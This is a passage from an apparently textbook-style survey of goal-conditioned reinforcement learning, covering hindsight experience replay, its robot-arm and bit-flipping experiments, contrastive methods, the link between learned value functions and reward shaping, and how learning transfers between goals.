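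The new output also makes the distance between the two embeddings represent the number of steps to the goal. If k steps remain after an action, the correct value is γ^k, and the network outputs this value when the embeddings are a distance of k apart. It learns these distances from the pseudo-rewards, without anyone defining progress. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) builds on the same identity. In environments without randomness, the best value is exactly γ to the power of the shortest-path distance.

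Straight-line distance can't always match the number of steps between states. If each state is a pair of bits and each step flips one bit, 00 and 11 are two steps apart, and 01 and 10 are each one step from both. On an exact map, 01 and 10 would both have to lie halfway between 00 and 11, and so at the same point, but they are two steps apart. Placing the four states at the corners of a square gets some distances wrong but still puts states one step apart closer together than states two steps apart. Moves that are hard to reverse are a bigger problem, because a straight line is equally long in both directions, while dropping off a ledge may take one step and climbing back twenty. Many newer methods therefore use a *quasimetric*, a distance that can depend on the direction of travel but still obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from one state to another is never greater than the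 total distance through a third.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

Direct bootstrapping already trains on goals that the agent wasn't pursuing, but it picks them at random, which works in a small world. A two-room Lava World with ten-by-ten rooms has at most 200 squares, so a random goal will match the state that a step reached at least once in 200 draws on average. With a fifty-bit state, it would match about once in a quadrillion draws, and nearly every update would again be for a goal that the step didn't reach. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead picks goals that the agent has reached.

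HER needs two things from the designer. One is the success predicate f_g(s), the test of whether state s achieves goal g. The other is a mapping m(s) that takes any state and returns a goal which that state achieves. In the bit-flipping task, the mapping returns the state itself. If a robot has to move a box to some position, m(s) is the position of the box, and f_g(s) checks whether the box is within a set tolerance of g. The method then repeats these steps:

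1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and let the agent act for one episode with g as part of its input.
2. Store every step in the replay buffer together with g and its reward, which is 0 if the new state achieves g and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Choose one or more goals that the episode achieved. The simplest choice is m(s_T), where s_T is the final state.
4. Store every step again with the chosen goal in place of g, and recompute the reward for that goal.
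5. Draw random samples from the buffer and train on them with an off-policy algorithm such as DQN.

The relabelled records are accurate because the goal doesn't affect what an action does. However, the agent chose those actions while aiming for the original goal g, so the algorithm has to be off-policy.

### A four-bit episode

Suppose an agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111 and flips the first bit, the third, the third again and then the second. It ends at 1100, so HER stores the episode a second time with 1100 as the goal.

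| Bit flipped | New state | Wrong bits, target 1111 | Reward, target 1111 | Wrong bits, goal 1100 | Reward, goal 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1000 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| third | 1010 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| third | 1000 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| second | 1100 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original target, all four rewards are −1, so the records don't distinguish the useful flips from the one that undid earlier progress. Relabelling the records with the goal 1100 makes the last reward 0, which is enough for a plain table to learn from, without a neural network. If all the table's estimates start at zero and the step size is 1, one update on each record leaves the estimate for the correct move in state 1000, flipping the second bit, at 0 and lowers the estimate for the wrong move, flipping the third bit, to −1.

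But a table has separate entries for the goals 1100 and 1111, so none of this changes its estimates for 1111. A network can apply what it learns about 1100 to 1111, but only some of it holds for both goals. In state 1000, flipping the second bit is a good move for both, while flipping the third is a mistake for 1100 and a good move for 1111. A network that learned to avoid flipping the third bit in that state would do worse on 1111, the original target. The rule that works for both goals is to flip a bit when it differs from the corresponding bit of the goal. HER supplies successes for many different goals, and this rule is a simple way to fit them all, though HER doesn't build it into the network.

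With four bits, the agent could learn each goal separately. There are only sixteen possible goals, and some other episode will soon end at 1111, so relabelling could eventually fill the whole table of 1,024 entries. With fifty bits, there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible goals. A run of 160,000 episodes involves at most 320,000 of them, counting both the original goals and the final states, so the chance that a new goal is among them is at most about 1 in 3.5 billion. An agent that reliably solves the fifty-bit task must therefore be using what it learned about other goals.

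*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* helps separate the effect of relabelling from that of giving the network the goal as an input. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs values for every goal at once, including all 512 goals in a version of the video game Craftax. Every recorded step updates the values for all 512, so the agent learns from any goal it achieves by accident. The network can't use similarities in how the goals are described, though its outputs share earlier layers. It did better than networks that take the goal as an input on many hard goals, but often did worse on easy ones, probably because it has to divide its capacity among all the goals. A combination of both kinds of network did best. So when there are only a few hundred goals, thorough relabelling can achieve a lot even without the goal as an input. The approach is impractical for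 fifty-bit targets, which would require about a quadrillion outputs for each action.

### What the experiments found

With HER, the DQN that had stalled at thirteen bits easily solved the task for up to fifty, the largest number that Andrychowicz and colleagues report. The task suits HER unusually well, because even an agent that flips bits at random produces episodes whose relabelled goals are almost as far from the start as the real targets. On average, fifty random flips change about 22 of the fifty bits, and a random target differs from the starting row in 25.

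In *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017) ran a version of the test in which every episode started from the same row of zeros. DQN with HER learned the task with both 8 and 16 bits, while plain DQN learned neither. The 8-bit version has only 256 states, and another algorithm learned it without hindsight, so plain DQN must have been able to reach some goals by chance. The thirteen-bit limit evidently depends on the implementation and the length of training. Both groups found a large gain from relabelling.

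Andrychowicz and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In the *pushing* task, the arm had its fingers locked and had to move a box to a target on a table. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, it had to move a box to a target in the air. The reward was −1 until the object was close enough to the target. In the evaluation, an episode succeeded if the object ended up within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. They trained the arm with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, in which a second network learns to choose the action.

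Plain DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states, known as count-based exploration, led to some progress on sliding and none on the others. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that HER helped when only one goal mattered but failed with the shaped rewards they tried.

These tasks are less forgiving than bit-flipping because, if the arm never touches the box, the relabelled goal is the place where the box already was. Every reward is then 0, and the episode contains no information about how to move the box. Lifting the box by chance is even rarer than touching it. For pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the gripper held the box and started half of the training episodes from there, because they couldn't train a successful policy otherwise. They later found that this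 wasn't necessary if some of the targets were on the table and the rest in the air. Easier goals could replace the demonstration, but someone had to choose a suitable range of goals.

The choice of achieved goals also affects the results. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried using the final state of the episode ("final") and k random states from later in the same episode ("future"), from anywhere in it ("episode"), or from all of training so far ("random"). All except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but only "future" did so for sliding. It worked best with k at 4 or 8. The four-bit episode suggests why later states are more useful. The "episode" strategy could pair the last flip, from 1000 to 1100, with the goal 1010, which the agent had already reached and left. That flip doesn't lead to 1010, so it adds another failure to the records. Values of k above 8 made the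 results worse because too few records kept their original goals, and even at k = 8 only one in nine do.

The best strategy also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues (2025) added HER to an AlphaZero-style system, which searches ahead through possible moves and trains its network on the results. On fifty-bit flipping, the system learned best with four "future" goals, while "final" was ineffective. Vazaios and colleagues attribute the failure of "final" to the penalty of −1 per step, which made the returns of relabelled episodes almost the same as those of the original failed episodes.

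Finally, Andrychowicz and colleagues transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot without further training on it. A separate network, trained only on simulated images, estimated the box's position from the robot's camera. The policy succeeded in two of five trials because it had trained on exact positions and wasn't robust to small errors in the estimates. After retraining in simulation with about 1 cm of random noise in its observations, it succeeded in five of five. Five trials of each version are too few for reliable success rates, but they show that a policy trained only on sparse rewards could work outside the simulator.

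### Methods in 2025 and 2026

DQN and DDPG, the algorithms first used with relabelling, are no longer the usual choices for such tasks, but relabelling itself is still widely used. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* calls HER the "ubiquitous" method for relabelling goals when the reward is binary and comes at the end. The biggest change has been in how agents learn from the relabelled data.

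Goal-conditioned supervised learning uses no rewards or Q-values. It treats each relabelled episode as a demonstration and trains the policy to copy it. This is simple and stable, but the policy also copies detours. In the four-bit episode, the agent flipped the third bit in state 1000 and later reached 1100, so the flip counts as a demonstration of how to get from 1000 to 1100. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, point out that the method also ignores the original goal, so the agent never learns that its actions failed to achieve it. (HER keeps a copy of each step with the original goal, though the agent learns little from a long run of −1s.) The method they propose adds a second training signal, which discourages actions that led to a state far from the original goal. The agent learns to judge this distance from which states occur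 close together in its experience.

*Contrastive* reinforcement learning keeps the two streams of the UVFA but changes how they are trained. Given a state and an action, the network learns to pick out a state from later in the same episode among states from other episodes. It scores each candidate state by the distance between the embeddings, and the policy learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it receives. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved this method's performance by factors of 2 to 50. The deeper agents beat several alternatives, including two algorithms with HER, on eight of ten simulated tasks. Some abilities appeared abruptly as depth increased. In one maze, a humanoid controlled by a 64-layer network fell over at a wall, while one controlled by a 256-layer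 network learned to vault it.

Jeon and Lee use the link between values and distances to learn about distant goals from a fixed set of recordings. Ordinary updates pass value back one or a few steps at a time, so errors build up over long routes. Jeon and Lee instead split each recorded stretch in half repeatedly until only single steps remain, which takes ten levels of halving for a stretch of 1,024 steps. They then train on the shortest pieces first, using the fact that the value of a stretch is the product of the values of its halves. Since a recorded route may not be the shortest, a second training signal with relabelled goals combines pieces of different recordings into shorter routes. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, a standard benchmark, their method scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

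Relabelling has also spread to goals in ordinary language, where no simple mapping from states to achieved goals exists. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. GRPO, a common training method for these models, compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same instruction, so it provides no learning signal if all of them fail. Xu and colleagues have a vision-language model watch one failed attempt and write an instruction that it did satisfy. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl might have put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. The vision-language model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and the robot trains on both these scores and the original ones.

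On simulated tasks, this matched the final performance of GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. GRPO is on-policy, so the method has to correct for the change of instruction. Rauber and colleagues had worked out the exact correction for policy-gradient methods. It multiplies together one ratio for every step so far, where each ratio is the probability of the recorded action under the new instruction divided by its probability under the old one. Over a long robot episode, the product has a median of about 2 in a trillion, so Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step and accept a small bias.

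*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method for language models, relabelling a calculation that led to a wrong answer as a correct solution to a modified problem. In these settings, the quality of the relabelling depends on how well a model identifies what an attempt achieved. Xu and colleagues let their vision-language model report that an attempt had accomplished nothing, or report uncertainty about whether an attempt had succeeded, and the gains shrank when they removed either option.

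## The view that the two methods come to the same thing

Reward shaping and training on many goals both give an agent something to learn from before it first succeeds at the target task. Some researchers suspect that they are two forms of one method, a view that dates back to hindsight experience replay (HER). The view has a mathematical basis, since the best possible potential function for a goal is the function that a network trained on many goals learns to approximate.

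### The reviewer's objection

In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the HER paper, Reviewer 1 liked the idea but worried that it would rarely apply "without a tremendous amount of task insight". The reviewer gave the example of a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. Relabelling a missed shot is useful once the robot can kick. Until then the ball never moves, and relabelling helps no more than it did for an arm that never touched its box. To speed up the earlier stages, the designer would have to add goals for reaching the ball, touching it with the foot and aiming. Designers had already used potential-based shaping to guide agents through such stages, so to the reviewer HER didn't "feel particularly different". The reviewer suggested that HER might be a version of reward shaping that worked better with deep learning.

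Andrychowicz and colleagues agreed that there was a connection and pointed to an experiment in which HER did much better than shaped rewards. The reviewer correctly replied that this didn't address the question, because the shaping in that experiment was not potential-based. Those rewards replaced the sparse reward instead of adding to it, and used the distance to the target, or the change in that distance, without the discount factor. The reviewer then asked again which method learns better from the same subgoals, if both need someone to identify them. HER's good results might come more from the choice of subgoals than from the relabelling.

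The pick-and-place task supports the reviewer's view, because Andrychowicz and colleagues had to supply an easier stage, either a recorded grasp or easier targets. Bit-flipping is a counterexample, because every row of bits counts as a goal, so nobody has to pick out useful ones.

### The best potential is a value function

Let V*(s, g) be the value of state s for an agent that pursues goal g as well as possible, and suppose the designer uses it as the potential. The total reward for a step is then

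r + γV*(s', g) − V*(s, g)

The first two terms add up to Q*(s, a, g), the value of taking this action and then acting as well as possible. If actions have random effects, this holds on average. The total is therefore Q*(s, a, g) − V*(s, g). Since V* is the highest Q* in the state, the total is 0 for a best action and negative for any other.

In the bit-flipping task with γ = 0.98, a state with three wrong bits has a value of −1.98. A right flip leads to a state with a value of −1 and gives a shaped reward of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) + 1.98 = 0. A wrong flip leads to a state with a value of −2.94 and gives a shaped reward of −1 + 0.98 × (−2.94) + 1.98 = −1.90.

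| Wrong bits | V* | Total reward, right flip | Total reward, wrong flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.98 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1.94 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 0 | −1.90 |
| 4 | −2.94 | 0 | −1.86 |

According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the best achievable value in the shaped task under this potential is 0 in every state. An agent can therefore choose well by looking only at the next reward, which removes the problem of delayed reward. When d bits are wrong, flipping a correct bit earns −1.98 × 0.98^(d−1), which is negative at every distance, whereas its total under the hand-made potential is not.

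The potential doesn't have to be exact for this to work. Two flips from the same state differ only in where they lead, so an error that is the same in every state doesn't change their ranking. When three bits are wrong, flipping a wrong bit leads to a state worth 1.94 more than the state reached by flipping a correct one, and the right flip keeps the higher total as long as errors in the estimates don't erase that difference.

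A universal value function approximator estimates these values. If it is trained well, it provides a nearly ideal potential for every goal, and the designer can obtain the potential for a new goal by changing the input. Wiewiora proved that in tabular Q-learning, adding a potential is equivalent to changing the starting values. So an agent that starts on a new goal with a table filled with the approximator's values learns exactly as if those values were shaping its reward.

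### Learned values as shaping rewards

Researchers were turning learned values into shaping rewards well before HER. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) gave an agent two descriptions of each state, one specific to the current task, such as a position on a map, and one that kept its meaning across tasks, such as a sensor reading. After each task, the agent learned to use the sensor readings alone to predict the values of the states it had visited. In the next task, those predictions supplied the starting values or, equivalently, a shaping reward.

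In Konidaris and Barto's experiment, the agent had to steer a rod around obstacles until its tip touched a target. The rod could sense five beacons, one of them on the target, whose signals faded with distance. The agent trained in randomly generated worlds of 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 squares and then had to find the target in a 40 × 40 world. Training in just one small world significantly reduced the number of steps it needed to reach the target for the first time. They describe the learned shaping function as a form of generalisation, closely related to function approximation.

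Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025), in *ViVa*, used a network that takes the goal as an input. They trained it to estimate V(s, g) on about 3,000 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday activities, then on video from the simulated environment. The estimate amounts to minus the discounted number of steps from the current image to the goal image. While the agent trained, the network stayed fixed and its output was part of the reward:

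r + V(s, g)

This guided a simulated ant through a maze to goals that the earlier data didn't cover. The video of people helped, especially when there was little data from the environment, but wasn't enough by itself.

Dashora and colleagues add the value itself to the reward, not its change from one state to the next. They note that the potential-based form would provably preserve the best policies, but they found it made returns more variable and feared this would destabilise training. Their version also preserves the best policies if the values are exact and actions have predictable effects, because the shortest route brings the agent closer to the goal as fast as possible at every step.

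Errors in the network's values can change that. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the network gives a value of 0 to a state that is actually twenty steps from the goal. An agent that waits there receives no penalty. If the other values are right, travelling to the goal brings about 167 in discounted penalties, and staying at the goal forever with a reward of 1 per step would offset only about 82 of that, so the agent does best by never leaving the misjudged state. In potential-based form, the bonuses along the same route would add up to zero.

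Errors are also likely for faraway goals, where guidance matters most. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024), which shapes rewards with goal-conditioned values learned from earlier experience, notes that accurate estimates for such goals can be extremely difficult to obtain.

The agent's own current estimates can also serve as the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback loop this creates, in which the estimates determine the bonuses and the bonuses then change the estimates. It suggests computing the potential from a more slowly updated copy of the network or updating the potential less often, but calls neither an established solution.

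A simpler problem arises with a goal the agent has never reached, because its own value estimates can't show which actions lead there. The bit-flipping agent that had seen only rewards of −1 estimated the value of every flip in every state at −50. Using −50 as the potential everywhere gives each flip a bonus of 0.98 × (−50) + 50 = 1, whether the flip is right or wrong. The useful information that shaping delivers has to come from somewhere else, such as other goals, other tasks or a designer.

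### One goal and no reward

In these examples, a person decided to put the value function into the reward. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, trained agents with no reward, giving them only one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin. Later analysis found that something much like a shaped reward was guiding the agents.

The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to pick out a later state of the same episode, s⁺, from among other states. Nearer states are more likely to serve as s⁺. Here one network, φ, turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another, ψ, does the same for each candidate state, and the candidate's score is the dot product of the two lists. Training increases

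e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(s⁺)) / Σ e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(s_j))

where the sum runs over s⁺ and the others. This is the probability of picking out the true later state from the group. Together the two networks form the *critic*. After successful training, its scores satisfy

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

where ρ(g) measures how often g appears as a future state in the data overall. The last term is the same for every action, so ranking actions by score is the same as ranking them by their Q-value for the goal g. The policy, or *actor*, learns to choose actions with high scores, with some added randomness.

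Earlier contrastive methods gave the agent a range of goals to pursue while it collected experience, but Liu and colleagues always gave it the one hard goal. They still used later states from the replay buffer as goals when they updated the policy, so the agent learned about many goals in hindsight.

The researchers had expected the method to work poorly. Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic has no data about that goal, so its scores for it should be meaningless. The method also doesn't explicitly reward exploration. The researchers tested it on three simulated robot arm tasks and a spiral maze, with five training runs for each. The tasks were hard enough that random actions never succeeded.

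| Task | Random episodes without a success | Average trials before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

In the block task, the arm learned to move its gripper, then push the block, then pick it up, before it had put the block in the right place. Agents with the single hard goal also did better than agents that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

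Liu and colleagues then tested other algorithms on the single hard goal. Soft actor-critic rarely reached it, whether it used the sparse reward, the sparse reward with HER, or a dense reward designed for the task. With the dense reward, its reward rose during training, but the agent still seldom reached the goal. These results don't show how HER would have done with a range of practice goals, because HER also collected its data under the single hard goal.

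The benefit of the single hard goal depended on the form of the critic. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists and their dot product with one network that took the state, action and goal together, collecting data with only the hard goal did worse than using a range of goals. Updating the policy only for the hard goal also hurt performance. The agent evidently benefited from learning about other goals, even though it was never told to pursue them during data collection.

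### The reward inside the critic

Liu and colleagues could not explain the exploration. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation in terms of an implicit reward. Their starting point is an alignment assumption: once the critic is trained, the list for a state and action equals the average of the lists for the states that follow,

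φ(s, a) = the expected value of ψ(s_f)

where s_f is a future state, with states further ahead counting for less. Taking the dot product with ψ(g) on both sides gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of Σ γ^t ψ(s_t)·ψ(g)

The actor maximises the left side. The right side, apart from the constant, is an ordinary return in which each state s_t gives a reward of ψ(s_t)·ψ(g). The actor therefore behaves like a standard reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the similarity between the current state and the goal, measured with the critic's lists.

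At the start of training, all states have similar lists, so every state looks like the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, the similarity of visited states then falls to zero if none of them is the goal. This happens because the critic has to tell states apart, and the parts their lists share don't help it do that. Bastankhah and colleagues scale every list to length 1, so a large shared part leaves less room for the differences.

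For example, suppose each list has a component of size 0.9 in the direction of the goal, and the rest points in a different direction for each state. If matching lists are identical, a true pair scores 1 and a false pair scores 0.9² = 0.81, a gap of only 0.19. Removing the shared component widens the gap to 1, so training removes it. The lists for places the agent has already searched then become less similar to the goal's list, and the agent moves on to places whose lists are still similar to it. Once the agent finds the goal, the goal becomes a true later state for every state on the path to it, so training pulls those states' lists toward ψ(g). This second effect has been observed in experiments but not proved.

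Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without neural networks to test whether the networks were responsible. Each state had its own list of 16 numbers in a lookup table, and the agent knew where each action led. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks of different sizes have to move from one peg to another, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before the agent first reached it and more similar afterwards.

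Bastankhah and colleagues then replaced the lists with a table of similarity scores, one for every pair of states, and trained it with the same contrastive objective. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. They conclude that the exploration comes from learning *low-rank* representations, in which a few numbers per state determine all the similarities, and not from neural networks.

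That conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because the lists are themselves a simple case of function approximation in the broad sense. They share parameters across many pairs of states, so changing one state's list changes its similarity to every other state, whereas changing an entry in the full table changes only that entry. The factorised table that Schaul and colleagues used to train their UVFA shares parameters in much the same way. Neural networks can also make unvisited states near a searched area look less like the goal. In a simulated maze with an extra dimension irrelevant to the goal, the network version visited about 40% of the cells, compared with 65% for an agent given a novelty bonus.

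The equation in the alignment assumption can hold exactly only if all the future states of a given state and action have the same list, because an average of different lists of length 1 is always shorter than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this happens when the recorded trajectories share no states, which is unrealistic in a small maze. They also show that if the lists spread evenly over all directions in a high-dimensional space, φ(s, a) is proportional to the average, which is enough to leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Both results apply to a fully trained critic, but exploration happens during training. Liu and colleagues' original method also didn't scale the lists to length 1.

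The stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfered with the critic. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room the same list as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and it often detoured through the patch even when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided the room and found another route. In a third experiment, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal partway through training. The agent headed for the nearest area that the critic rated as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

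### What remains different

The detours show how this implicit reward differs from potential-based shaping. The agent receives a state's similarity as reward for as long as it stays there, so visiting a patch that resembles the goal is rewarding in itself. Potential-based shaping would subtract on the way out the bonus it added on the way in. Training would normally lower the similarity of a patch that isn't the goal, but the experiment kept the patch's list fixed. The critic therefore produces a kind of reward shaping, as the view predicts, but without the guarantee that makes potential-based shaping attractive.

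HER needs no such guarantee because it adds nothing to the reward, but its network may generalise badly to a new goal. An agent that acts on wrong estimates without further training will make mistakes, whereas one that uses them as a potential still receives the task's own reward and can correct them, although it may first have to reach the goal despite them. Konidaris and Barto make a related point about tables. Function approximation sometimes prevents an algorithm from converging, but their learned shaping function can't, because it sets the starting values of new states without disturbing the values of old ones. They call this a safer but less broad form of generalisation.

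Shaping also relies on the designer's knowledge of how actions work, whereas HER relies on the agent's experience. Minus the number of wrong bits is an excellent potential only because the designer knows that each action flips one bit. With the rewired switches from earlier, each action also flips the bit's right-hand neighbour, if there is one. Going from 000 to 100 then takes all three actions, although only one bit is wrong. The old potential for 000 is still −1, but the correct value is −1.98, so someone has to notice the rewiring and work out a new potential. An agent using HER needs new experience, but the designer can keep the same test of whether the bits match the target.

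Reviewer 1 would reply that in harder tasks the designer of an HER system also has to supply knowledge, by choosing the goals. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this, since HER failed on their tasks when it had only the hard goal to pursue. But their own agents learned to reach, push and grasp without anyone naming those stages, so training on goals doesn't always require a person to identify subgoals.

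The method also affects what an agent can reuse afterwards. A formula such as minus the number of wrong bits works for any target, but a table trained with it still has to learn each target separately, while a network that takes the goal as an input may not need to. NIPS Reviewer 3 thought that HER would transfer knowledge much less effectively if goals were separate labels with no notion of distance between them.

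Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with one hard goal could also reach easier goals on the way to it, most clearly in the box and peg tasks. They then initialised an agent for the bin task with the networks of one that had trained for 15 million steps to put a block in a box. Over three runs, this sped up learning slightly.

Learned shaping can still help after the environment changes in ways that a goal input can't handle. A network that has learned the values of positions on one map is of little use on another, whatever goal it is given. Konidaris and Barto's shaping function still worked in a larger world with different obstacles, because it relied on beacon signals that meant the same thing in both worlds.

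## Does learning about one goal carry over to another?

Training on many goals relies on learning about one goal carrying over to another, whereas reward shaping hardly relies on this. The claim that learning carries over has three versions, which differ greatly in strength. Suppose a robot has learned to push a box to various points on a table. The weakest version is that it can *fill in* missing pairs, pushing the box from a familiar place to a familiar target even though it never practised the two together. A stronger version is that it can *interpolate*, reaching a new target that lies among the ones it practised. The strongest is that it can *extrapolate*, reaching targets in a part of the table where it never had one. The evidence for filling in and interpolation is fairly good. Extrapolation mostly works badly unless someone builds the right structure into the network or its inputs.

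### The first tests

Schaul and colleagues tested all three claims in small grid worlds when they introduced the UVFA, the network that takes the goal as an input. They measured *policy quality*, the discounted reward the agent collects, scaled so that random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1. An agent that always reaches the goal but takes longer than necessary loses points, so policy quality is not a success rate.

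To test whether missing values could be filled in, they gave each state and each goal an arbitrary label, so the inputs didn't show which goals were close together. They then hid part of the table of correct values and reconstructed it by matrix factorisation, using seven numbers per state and seven per goal. Policy quality declined only gradually as they hid more of the table, up to 80% of it. The reconstruction works because using so few numbers restricts what the missing entries can be. For example, if one number per state and one per goal were enough, each entry would be the product of the two, so a table with 2 and 4 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second would need 6 as the next entry. An agent that learned by Q-learning, without being given any correct values, also did well after training on about a quarter of the state-goal pairs, though it never became optimal.

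To test interpolation, Schaul and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the goals in a seven-by-seven room, showing it states and goals as small pictures of the room. They report a useful level of quality on the other half. This is a mild test because the split was random, so an untrained goal with four open neighbouring squares has a trained goal next to it about 15 times in 16. Their evidence for generalisation to new pellets in Ms. Pac-Man is a visual comparison of value maps for five of them, and they describe the resulting play only informally, as decent.

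Training on some goals can also make new ones faster to learn. In a world with three rooms, a network that had already trained on some goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, while a network that started from scratch needed about 100,000.

The extrapolation test used a grid with four rooms. All the training goals were in three of them and the test goals were in the fourth, where policy quality was 24% ± 8%, clearly better than random but far from good. The network had already trained on the fourth room's squares as states, with goals in the other rooms. The parts of the network that process states and goals shared features, so what it had learned about those states could help with goals there.

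### How the goal is described

A network can treat two goals alike only if their descriptions have something in common. Three goals on a grid can be described by their coordinates or by *one-hot* labels, where each goal has its own slot that holds a 1 while the other slots hold 0.

| | Coordinates | One-hot label |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A | (2, 3) | 1 0 0 |
| Goal B | (2, 4) | 0 1 0 |
| Goal C | (9, 9) | 0 0 1 |
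| Distance between A and B | 1 | 1.41 |
| Distance between A and C | 9.22 | 1.41 |

When goals are given as coordinates, B is almost the same input as A, so a network trained on A and C will usually treat B much like A. When goals are given as labels, B is no closer to A than C is. If the agent trains only on A and C, B's slot always holds 0, so training never adjusts the weights attached to it, and they are still at their random starting values when the slot first holds a 1.

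This supports the doubt that Reviewer 3 of the HER paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues raised about separate labels. Such labels are still good enough for filling in missing values, as the reconstructed table showed, because every goal there had some known values. The goal space doesn't have to be continuous either. Rows of bits work well because each goal has many bits, and the agent has seen each bit as both 0 and 1.

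Coordinates can also mislead, because if a wall separates A from B, similar inputs need very different values. Wang and colleagues, who trained the very deep networks described earlier, saw this problem in a maze where a four-legged robot first has to move away from its goal. A 4-layer critic seemed to rate positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, while a 64-layer critic's values reflected the maze's layout.

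Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) compared several descriptions directly in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*. They trained a simulated arm to grasp any of five objects and tested it on three new ones.

| How the arm receives the goal | Success, familiar objects | Success, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 13% | 20% |
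| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Mask showing where the object is | 89% | 90% |

Labels worked badly everywhere, so their 20% isn't evidence of carry-over. With pictures, the arm learned the training objects but apparently not features that new objects share. A mask is an image that is white where the object appears in the camera's view and black elsewhere. It shows the arm where to reach, and a new object's mask looks much like an old one's.

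The masks in the table came from the simulator, which has every object's exact position. When a pretrained object detector supplied the masks instead, the policy still grasped 90% of familiar objects and between 67% and 82% of new ones, with the lowest figure in the most crowded scenes. Much of the generalisation then depended on the detector rather than the policy. The reward in this experiment depended on the distance to the object, so the results concern goal descriptions and don't show that the arm could have learned from a sparse reward.

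### Joining separate pieces of experience

Filling in is harder when no recorded episode goes from the state to the goal. One episode might lead from a start S to a waypoint W, and another from W to a goal G. To get from S to G, the agent has to combine the two, which researchers call *stitching*.

Q-learning can stitch with a plain table. Suppose each leg takes one step, reaching the goal earns 1, and γ = 0.98. Training on the second episode gives the step from W to G a value of 1 for goal G. An update on the first episode, with G as its goal, then gives the step from S to W a value of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The goals don't need to be similar, but the first episode must be trained on a goal it never reached. Relabelling it only with its own later states wouldn't include G. *Monte Carlo* methods learn from the returns of whole recorded episodes, so with a table they can't stitch the two episodes,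 because no episode from S earned a reward for reaching G.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compared temporal difference and Monte Carlo methods in a grid world where the agent picks up boxes and puts them down. In one setup, the agent trained on moving all the boxes from one quarter of a six-by-six grid to a neighbouring quarter, and was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN, with half of its relabelled goals drawn at random and half from later in the episode, was nearly perfect on the test with one box, but its performance fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. The Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training even with one box.

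When there are several boxes, an agent can carry one to the opposite quarter while others are still at the start. The training tasks never required boxes to be in opposite quarters at once, so the agent then faces an unfamiliar state as well as an unfamiliar pair. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more such failures as they added boxes.

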